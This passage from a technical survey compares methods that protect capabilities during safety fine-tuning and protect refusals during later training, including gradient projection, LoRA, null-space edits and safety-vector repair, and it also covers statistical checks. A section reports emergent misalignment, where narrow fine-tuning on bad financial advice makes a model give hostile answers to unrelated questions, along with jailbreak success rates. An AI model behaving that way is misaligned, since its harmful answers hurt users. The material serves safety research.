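2. Build an orthonormal basis U by subtracting from each gradient the part that lies along the earlier ones and scaling the remainder to length one. Drop a gradient if almost nothing remains.
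3. Compute the gradient g on a batch of safety examples and replace it with g − UUᵀg.
4. Move the weights a small step against this new gradient.
5. After K steps, rebuild U, because the capability gradients change as the weights move. K was 30 for SFT and 5 for DPO.

If the capability gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), U spans the first two axes. Projecting out U turns a safety gradient of (3, 4, 12) into (0, 0, 12), which keeps 144/169, or 85%, of its squared length. A small step along the third axis changes neither capability loss to first order. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions with this property, the projected gradient lowers the safety loss fastest. The projection removes overlap of either sign, so it also removes any part of the safety step that would have improved a capability.

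The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on 10,000 safety examples. WildChat measures refusals of toxic requests, and AdvGLUE measures accuracy on deliberately altered text. GPM is an earlier projection method from continual learning research.

| Method | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.83 | 16.00 | 3.33 | 64.33 | 77.55 |
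| SFT | 90.48 | 64.20 | 0.79 | 57.30 | 69.48 |
| SFT, averaged with the original weights | 66.65 | 45.60 | 2.24 | 61.74 | 73.82 |
| SFT with LoRA | 95.54 | 68.80 | 0.67 | 51.39 | 69.78 |
| SFT with 10,000 general examples added | 70.38 | 26.60 | 3.47 | 53.42 | 75.35 |
| SFT with GPM | 86.66 | 61.60 | 1.06 | 61.92 | 68.81 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 87.37 | 57.60 | 3.61 | 63.03 | 69.72 |

OGPSA recovered all of the lost SimpleQA score and most of the lost IFEval score, but did three points worse on StrongReject and nearly seven points worse on WildChat. It barely improved the AdvGLUE score. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and just over 4 hours with the general examples.

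The paper's summary figure, the average percentage change over ten benchmarks, rose from 33.91% with SFT to 39.06% with OGPSA. That improvement depends entirely on SimpleQA, without which the average would be about 46% for SFT and 42% for OGPSA. Percentage changes give great weight to benchmarks with low starting scores, such as SimpleQA and WildChat, and Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual scores.

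Weaker safety training could explain some of the preserved capability. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was safety-trained with DPO, OGPSA raised IFEval from 41.22 to 63.77, but StrongReject fell from 97.66 to 85.89. A LoRA version with a similar StrongReject score (87.35) reached 58.99 on IFEval, so much of that gain was possible without any projection. The best evidence for OGPSA comes from Qwen after SFT followed by DPO, where IFEval rose from 51.94 to 63.96, SimpleQA from 0.53 to 3.03, and StrongReject slightly, from 95.53 to 97.14. The WildChat score fell by only about two points.

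Sun and colleagues also tried different one-dimensional subspaces, and the choice of direction clearly mattered. After SFT on Qwen, projecting out only the helpfulness gradient left SimpleQA at 1.16, whereas projecting out only the truthfulness gradient raised it to 3.70. But projecting out a gradient from 200 school mathematics problems also raised SimpleQA, to 3.44, without reducing StrongReject. Perhaps mathematics and factual recall share gradient directions, or perhaps both kinds of data, which have definite right answers, counteract a general change in how the model answers questions. The cosines between these reference gradients would help to decide between the two explanations.

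Rebuilding U during training was essential to protecting factual recall. In SFT, the SimpleQA score was 0.79 without projection, 1.02 with a basis computed once at the start, and 3.61 with a basis rebuilt every 30 steps. In DPO, with rebuilding every 5 steps instead of 30, the corresponding scores were 1.57, 1.50 and 3.35. Blocking only the original model's capability directions therefore gave almost no protection, as one would expect if curvature makes fixed projections ineffective. Overlap measured once, before training, could likewise miss most of the overlap that causes the damage.

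One result doesn't fit the first-order explanation. Removing part of the safety gradient should slow the fall in the safety loss, but in DPO training it raised Qwen's StrongReject score from 63.60 to 72.64. Rebuilding the basis every two steps raised the score to 80.59.

The optimiser could also undo the orthogonality. The published algorithm takes plain gradient steps, but most fine-tuning uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately. For example, the gradient (2, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 2), but Adam's first step uses only the signs, (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 2) is −1. Projecting the gradient before Adam rescales it therefore does not guarantee that the weight change is orthogonal.

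### Does LoRA protect capabilities by being orthogonal?

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA achieves a similar separation without any projection. A layer with original weights W₀ and safety update Δ turns an input x into W₀x + Δx. They split the input into a part x₀ along the input directions of W₀ and a part x_Δ along those of Δ:

W₀x + Δx = W₀x₀ + W₀x_Δ + Δx₀ + Δx_Δ

The two middle terms are cross-terms. In W₀x_Δ, the original weights act on the safety part of the input, and in Δx₀, the safety update acts on the capability part. A matrix maps anything orthogonal to its input directions to zero, so both cross-terms vanish if the input directions of W₀ and Δ are orthogonal to each other.

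In most layers, an update can't be exactly orthogonal to all of W₀'s input directions, because the input directions of a square, full-rank W₀ span the whole space. Mou and colleagues measured orthogonality only to the strongest directions, usually eight and at most 20. An update orthogonal to those can still interfere with a capability that depends on a weaker direction.

The results nevertheless favour LoRA. The table covers SFT on about 4,000 refusals of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Attack success is the percentage of unsafe answers on the WildJailbreak test, and MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

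| Model | Attack success: original, full, LoRA | MATH-500: original, full, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05, 0.05, 7.80 | 71.2, 60.4, 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30, 0.05, 0.45 | 45.8, 32.6, 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70, 0.00, 7.15 | 10.0, 0.4, 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.55, 0.10, 6.10 | 74.8, 59.4, 71.0 |

In three of the four models, LoRA improved safety noticeably less than full fine-tuning did, so part of its advantage may come from milder training. The Llama result is the fairest comparison because almost no attacks succeeded after either method. Adding 12,000 general examples to full fine-tuning didn't close the gap for Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting model scored 61.4 on MATH-500, and 16.25% of the attacks still succeeded.

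Smaller weight changes can't explain the advantage, because the LoRA updates were larger than the full fine-tuning updates in most layers. The LoRA updates moved the activations less on harmless instructions and more on jailbreak prompts. Mou and colleagues wanted this pattern, and it is more direct evidence of selective change than the angles. But they never varied orthogonality while keeping the rest of the training fixed, and the learning rate also differed between the two methods.

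Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite for two of the same models. With LoRA, safety SFT lowered IFEval to 51.39 for Qwen and 51.20 for Llama, compared with 57.30 and 57.12 for full fine-tuning. After SFT and then DPO with LoRA, Llama scored only 16.82. Their full fine-tuning used the same learning rate as Mou and colleagues', but their LoRA learning rate was ten times higher. The data and most of the benchmarks also differed. If their LoRA updates were nearly orthogonal to the original weights, as low-rank updates usually are, then orthogonality alone doesn't protect capabilities.

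### Protecting refusals during later training

The same idea can protect safety from later fine-tuning. In safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), Zhang and colleagues estimate a low-rank subspace from safety gradients and remove from each task gradient the components that conflict with safety. Unlike OGPSA's projection, this rule depends on whether the overlap is positive or negative. They prove that training on the task still converges and that the loss of safety is bounded. They report that SPF almost fully recovers the model's original safety with no loss of task performance, even when the fine-tuning data was designed to make the model unsafe.

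A null-space projection protects a layer's outputs instead of a loss. Let the columns of X be the layer's inputs on a set of harmful prompts, and let P project onto the directions orthogonal to all of them. Then PX = 0, so replacing the update Δ with ΔP gives

(W₀ + ΔP)X = W₀X

The layer's output for those prompts is therefore unchanged. If every trained matrix gets the same treatment, the inputs to later layers don't change either, so the model's response stays the same however large the update is. Gradient projection guarantees this only for small steps.

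A few hundred prompts contain more tokens than a typical layer has dimensions, so their inputs can fill the whole space and leave no direction free for training. A practical method has to leave the weaker directions unprotected, which makes the protection approximate. Harmful and harmless prompts also use many of the same directions, so protecting one set can limit what the model learns from the other. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardSpace, which combines a null space of this kind with a split of the original weights. The split uses a form of SVD that accounts for the covariance of the inputs to separate safety-relevant components from the rest.

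LSSF, from Zhou and colleagues, repairs safety after fine-tuning by adding back a projected safety vector. To decide how many directions to keep in each layer, it computes each direction's share pᵢ of the squared singular values. It then adds directions, strongest first, until their part of the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, passes a chosen fraction of the total. This gives weak directions more weight than an energy rule, which applies the threshold to the sum of the shares. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a threshold of one half, the entropy rule keeps two directions and the energy rule keeps one.

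In the hardest repair test, Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer medical questions. BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference.

| Version | Refusals on AdvBench | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| After medical fine-tuning | 11% | 0.44 |
| With the whole safety vector added | 91% | 0.18 |
| With the projected safety vector added (LSSF) | 99% | 0.42 |

They also used the projection to reduce the alignment tax. Full fine-tuning on a jailbreak dataset raised the same model's refusals on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but cut its scores on IFEval from 81.65 to 35.01 and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 68.29 to 20.03. When they added only the projected part of this update to the original model, refusals again reached 98%, and the model scored 81.88 on IFEval and 68.52 on BBH.

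This is stronger evidence than the news-classification results because it tests broad capabilities at the same level of refusal, but it doesn't show that the chosen directions were responsible. Projection usually shrinks an update, and the original model already refused most of these requests, so scaling down the whole update might have produced the same result. A random projection adjusted to the same size would also have been a useful control. Ponkshe and colleagues included random projections when they tested finished updates, and found that removing alignment directions lowered harm and usefulness together.

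### Removing a persona subspace

The clearest random control comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice in a narrow domain makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for directions that represent the model's persona. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. SVD on the differences in activations gave up to four directions in each of three layers.

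Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. One version removed the persona component from the activations by replacing h with h − QQᵀh on every training pass, where the columns of Q are the persona directions. Nadaf switched off this projection before testing. Another version removed the corresponding component from the weight gradients. The last column is the share of answers to financial questions that still gave the bad advice the model was trained on.

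| Removed during fine-tuning | Broad misalignment | Narrow bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace, from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace, from activations | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Nothing, in the gradient experiment | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Persona subspace, from gradients | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Everything except the persona subspace, from gradients | 11.5% | 0.507 |

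Removing the subspace from the activations prevented all measurable misalignment, while removing a random subspace had no effect. But the model also stopped giving the bad financial advice. It may not have learned the training task, in which case there was nothing to spread to other topics.

Nadaf points out that the financial score can't settle this, because it comes from the same judge's alignment ratings as the main result. Any intervention that raises those ratings everywhere will push the financial score towards zero. Nadaf didn't test this model's general capabilities or its ability to portray a bad character on request.

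The random subspace matched the persona subspace in rank but not in how much of the activations it held. In a layer 5,120 wide, four random directions hold about 0.08% of an activation's squared length, whereas the model measurably uses the persona directions. Removing any other heavily used subspace might also have disrupted learning. When Nadaf first removed the persona subspace's overlap with the direction for the model's usual assistant character, misalignment still fell to zero, which rules out one such explanation.

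The gradient and activation results, which seem to contradict each other, should each be compared only with their own control, because the activation runs trained seven types of weight matrix and the gradient runs trained only two. There was also little overlap to remove. In a related test on three models that others had already fine-tuned into misalignment, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change. Nadaf reports that these weight directions overlap the misalignment direction at roughly chance level.

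Fine-tuning can move activations along a direction that no weight update contains. Suppose one layer writes direction a, and a later layer's existing weights turn a into the persona direction. If fine-tuning makes the first layer write more of a, the activations move along the persona direction too. Blocking updates along the persona direction wouldn't prevent this. The result is therefore evidence against using a subspace found in activations to restrict weight updates, but not against weight overlap as a cause of damage.

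Nadaf also tried a subspace taken from the weight updates of those three misaligned models. Blocking it during fine-tuning lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace of the same rank. The judged rate of misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the evidence was borderline when Nadaf grouped related prompts (p = 0.052). Unlike blocking the random subspace, blocking this subspace also made the model worse at portraying a competent bad character on request.

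Removing the persona subspace from the activations during training completely prevented misalignment, but removing it from an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by 36%. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt in which misalignment rose from 24% to 51% when a smaller model was steered away from the persona direction during training, instead of having the direction projected out. Pushing activations away from a direction and removing their component along it can therefore have opposite effects.

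### How strong are the controls?

| Intervention | Control using other directions | Size of the weight change | Learning of the intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | Gradients from different capability data | No matched run | Similar for Qwen after SFT and DPO, often lower elsewhere |
| LoRA safety training | None | Larger than full fine-tuning in most layers | Similar for Llama, lower for the other three models |
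| LSSF, jailbreak data | Random dropping of entries, but no random subspace | Not matched | Same refusal rates |
| Persona subspace, activations | Random subspace of the same rank | Not matched | Lost |
| Persona subspace, gradients | None for removal | Not matched | Similar |

For OGPSA, plain safety training is almost equivalent to a control that removes random directions. Two random directions among seven billion would hold less than a billionth of the gradient's squared length, so removing them would change almost nothing. But this control is too weak, because gradients from real text overlap more with one another than with random directions. In Nadaf's measurements, the first training step on harmless chat had a cosine of 0.024 with the gradient of a misalignment score, while a random direction had a cosine of about 0.000003. A fairer control would project out gradients from text unrelated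 to the protected capabilities.

Whether a defence seems necessary also depends on how well the model has learned the intended task when its safety is tested. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on harmless tasks and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. By the last pass, when task accuracy was usually highest, the two largest models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A defence that looks valuable after one pass could therefore look unnecessary after five. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing a target level of capability first and comparing safety at that level.

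They also found that an automated judge can misclassify lost ability as lost safety. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these answers unsafe. Zhou and colleagues used the same judge on models they had trained to output news categories. Some of the apparent loss of safety in that experiment may have come from models answering harmful requests with category names, and LSSF may have partly restored the ability to answer in sentences. This objection applies less to their medical experiment because its training answers were ordinary text.

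## How should a measure be chosen and checked for a given model?

The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know and what they can still change. Before training, they have only the starting model and the data. After training, they can also edit the weight update and test the edited model, which tells them more than a similarity score does. The table gives a reasonable choice for each of four tasks.

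| Task | What to compare | Measure | What it ignores | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening data before training | Gradients on the new data and on each ability to protect | Signed cosine or dot product | Curvature, and changes in the gradients during training | Gradients on unrelated text |
| Monitoring a run | Outputs of the current and starting models on prompts for each ability | KL divergence | Whether the new answers are better or worse | A run on neutral data with the same number of steps |
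| Explaining a loss already observed | The model with and without chosen directions of its update | Change in test scores | Joint effects with the directions left in | Random directions, and shrinking the whole update |
| Locating a loss by layer | The model with and without one layer's update | Recovery in test scores | Damage that depends on several layers together | Another layer with an equally large update |

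Some direct evidence supports screening by gradients. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained models on questions they had answered wrongly and checked which correct answers they then forgot. Among the known questions whose gradients opposed those of the new ones, most of the forgetting was in the third with the strongest opposition.

The amount of data matters as well. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* proposes that forgetting grows with the total overlap across all the new facts, and shrinks if the model was confident of the old answer. A million new facts about subjects named by random identifiers, which overlap little with real names, caused at most four percentage points of forgetting. A low score for a typical example therefore doesn't rule out interference from a very large dataset.

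*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a simple edit for explaining a loss. While fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B on new facts, the researchers paused at intervals, removed the strongest direction from each of 112 weight updates, tested the model and put the direction back. That direction accounted for about 15% of a typical update's squared size. As a control, they removed a random rank-one matrix of the same size.

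This control matches the size of the edit but not the size of the update that remains. Removing the strongest direction leaves 85% of the update's squared size, while subtracting a nearly orthogonal random matrix raises it to about 115%. Multiplying the whole update by 0.92, the square root of 0.85, would test whether shrinkage alone has the same effect as removing that direction.

### Six checks, in order

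1. Compute the score that chance would produce, using random subspaces of the same dimensions or representations with shuffled prompts.
2. Repeat the measurement at several ranks, such as 4, 16, 64 and 256, and compare each score with its own random baseline. A conclusion that holds at only one rank is probably an accident of that choice.
3. Repeat the training with new seeds to see how much the score varies when the kind of data stays the same.
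4. Test whether the measure predicts damage better than the update's total size and the KL divergence of the outputs do.
5. Predict the damage on tasks that played no part in choosing the measure, its rank or its layers, for example by leaving out one task at a time.
6. Use direct tests of capability and safety as the outcome to predict, and choose them before looking at any scores.

Repeated seeds are necessary because the variation between runs differs from model to model. When Altaf fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M twice on the same kind of data, the top 16 output directions overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51, compared with 0.26 to 0.32 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. An overlap of 0.30 would therefore be typical of repeated runs for the Qwen model but below the whole range for SmolLM2.

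Update size is a serious alternative to geometric measures for predicting forgetting. In *Geometry Conflict* (2026), a study of models trained on one task after another, update size had a rank correlation with forgetting of 0.48 in absolute value, compared with 0.59 for the best geometric measure and 0.30 for a measure of conflict between pairs of tasks. The best geometric measure's correlation rose from 0.16 in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 0.86 in one with 14 billion, so a result from a small model may not carry over to a large one.

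A predictor usually appears less accurate when it is tested on held-out tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' merging experiments, the average correlation for ViT-B/16 was 0.66 on the pairs used for fitting and 0.54 on pairs involving a new task.

The outcome tests need to cover many abilities, yet *CapTrack* (2026) finds that most earlier studies of forgetting tested only a small fraction of the relevant ones. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) shows how a narrow selection can miss large losses. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on invented news articles, its scores changed little on GPQA (from 30.3 to 28.4) and on a test of multi-step reasoning (from 39.8 to 40.7). But its score fell from 80.7 to 65.8 on IFEval and from 49.9 to 24.5 on hard mathematics problems.

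### Calibrating representation scores

Ordinary CKA includes each prompt's similarity to itself. These self-similarities are large in any model, and they dominate the score when there are many more neurons than prompts. Debiased CKA leaves them out. Let K and L be the two models' tables of similarities between n prompts, with the diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of ones. Then

h(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKL**1**) / (n − 2)] / [n(n − 3)]

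debiased CKA = h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) h(L, L))

The second and third terms of h replace ordinary centring. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. Ordinary CKA was 0.976, and debiased CKA was 0.001.

A score well above zero can be uninformative. Tang and colleagues found debiased scores of 0.61 to 0.80 between seven separately trained language models. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

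For measures without a known correction, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a general method:

1. Shuffle the prompts of one model 200 times and compute the score after each shuffle.
2. Sort these 200 scores together with the real one, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold τ.
3. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the real score is below the threshold.

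A score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.60 gives a calibrated score of 0.50. A researcher who reports the highest score over many pairs of layers must also take the highest score in every shuffle, because comparing more pairs raises the highest score expected by chance. When Gröger and colleagues did this for pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

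Calibration can itself introduce an error. *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that the threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers with the highest real scores. In the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the maximum changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Debiased CKA avoids this problem because its average chance score is zero in every layer.

A model and its fine-tuned copy started out identical, so they will almost always pass a shuffle test. Comparing them therefore still requires the baseline from copies fine-tuned with different seeds.

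### A pooled correlation that misleads

Suppose a researcher has six checkpoints, three from SFT and three from RL, and measures how much each update overlaps with a mathematics update. Suppose also that capability loss is exactly twice the update size, so overlap has no effect on it.

| Checkpoint | Overlap | Update size (% of weights) | Capability loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT 1 | 0.27 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
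| SFT 2 | 0.31 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| SFT 3 | 0.32 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| RL 1 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| RL 2 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| RL 3 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

To compute a correlation, multiply each checkpoint's deviation from the average overlap by its deviation from the average loss, and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. For all six checkpoints, the averages are 0.20 and 7, and

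r = 3.0 / √(0.0628 × 158.4) = 0.95

Within SFT, the averages are 0.30 and 12, and the products add up to

(−0.03)(0.4) + (0.01)(−2.0) + (0.02)(1.6) = 0

Within RL, the averages are 0.10 and 2, and the sum is

(−0.02)(0.8) + (−0.01)(−1.0) + (0.03)(0.2) = 0

The correlation is 0.95 overall but zero within each method. The SFT updates overlap more with mathematics, but they are also six times larger on average, and their size causes the damage. A developer who chose SFT 1 over SFT 2 for its lower overlap would lose an extra 2.4 points.

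A shuffle test reveals the mistake only if it shuffles losses within each of the two groups. Of the 720 ways to reassign the six losses, 17 give a correlation of at least 0.95, so the p-value is 0.024. If losses can move only between checkpoints trained with the same method, there are 36 ways, including the same 17, and the p-value is 0.47.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, report a real case with the same structure. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic and coding, one task at a time. SFT lowered scores on the other tasks by 5.1 points on average, and RL raised them by 2.3. The cosines between updates for different tasks were about 0.1 to 1 in absolute value for SFT and 0.00001 for RL. Zhu and colleagues attribute RL's advantage partly to its nearly orthogonal updates, but the SFT updates were also about 250 times larger.

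The SFT results alone don't show a simple link between the direction of the updates and the loss in performance. The mathematics and coding updates pointed in opposite directions, yet training on either task lowered the score on the other by only about 2.5 points. Training on either mathematics or science lowered the score on the other by about 7 points.

The training method can shape the geometry of updates regardless of the task. In *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026), the cosine between two SFT updates from different domains, or between two RL updates, was 10 to 100 times larger than the cosine between an SFT update and an RL update. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed SFT into RL one component at a time, with the same prompts and learning rates. RL concentrated its updates in fewer directions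 than SFT and, at small learning rates, rotated them faster. Both differences appeared only when training subtracted the average reward for each prompt.

### How many checkpoints and prompts are enough?

Correlations from a few checkpoints are very imprecise. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.6 with capability loss over 12 independently trained checkpoints. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

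1. Convert the correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.693.
2. Compute the standard error, 1/√(n − 3) = 1/3.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.040 and 1.346.
4. Convert back with r = tanh(z), which gives 0.04 and 0.87.

The measure could be almost useless or very good. With 30 checkpoints, the interval would be 0.31 to 0.79. Successive checkpoints from one run are not independent, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent checkpoints.

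For the six invented checkpoints, the same calculation gives an interval of 0.61 to 0.99. The interval excludes zero even though overlap had no effect, because a confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for a hidden cause such as update size. Within one method there are only three checkpoints, so n − 3 is zero and the formula gives no interval. In a real study, a correlation of zero over three checkpoints would be almost no evidence against the measure.

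Test scores also have sampling error. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three points. The three RL checkpoints differ by at most 1.8 points, so ranking them by their scores on such a benchmark could easily give the wrong order. Comparing the models' answers question by question reduces this error.

The number of prompts limits representation scores in a similar way. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that after shuffling, debiased CKA has a standard deviation of √(2 / (n(n − 3))) for n prompts, which is 0.077 for 20 prompts and 0.007 for 200. With 20 prompts, unrelated representations could therefore score 0.15.

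Debiasing doesn't remove all the bias either. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator when both the prompts and the neurons are samples from a larger population. The squared distance they study instead does have one. It resembles h(K, K) + h(L, L) − 2h(K, L), with a further correction for sampling neurons. For M prompts and N₁ and N₂ neurons, they bound its variance by a constant times

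distance² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

With 100 prompts and 4,096 neurons in each model, the prompts contribute 0.01 to ε and the neurons only 0.0005. Adding prompts would therefore reduce ε far more than adding neurons.

Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the error by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the distance on random resamples of both prompts and neurons. They warn that this is unreliable when the distance is close to zero, as it may be between a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy, and suggest alternatives such as a permutation test.

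### Computing cost

The estimates below are for a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, using 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each. They rely on the rule of thumb that a forward pass takes two operations per weight per token and a gradient takes about three times as many.

| Measurement | Trillions of operations | Relative to one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Top 64 directions of every matrix in one update | 6 | 0.002 |
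| Full SVD of every matrix in one update | 500 | 0.2 |
| Activations or output probabilities from one model | 2,800 | 1 |
| CKA, or KL divergence on existing answers, for two models | 5,600 | 2 |
| Gradient for one objective | 8,400 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on 9 million tokens | 378,000 | 135 |

Full SVD uses a GPU inefficiently, so it may take longer than a forward pass despite needing fewer operations. One gradient takes as much memory as the model, 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so storing a separate gradient for each of 1,000 examples would take 14 terabytes without compression.

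Even so, gradient measures need little computation. The ones that Zhou and colleagues found most useful for predicting merging needed only ten examples per task. Most of the computation goes into training enough models to validate a measure. Thirty fine-tuning runs would take about 4,000 times as much computation as the forward pass in the table, so choosing a weaker measure because it needs less computation hardly reduces the total.
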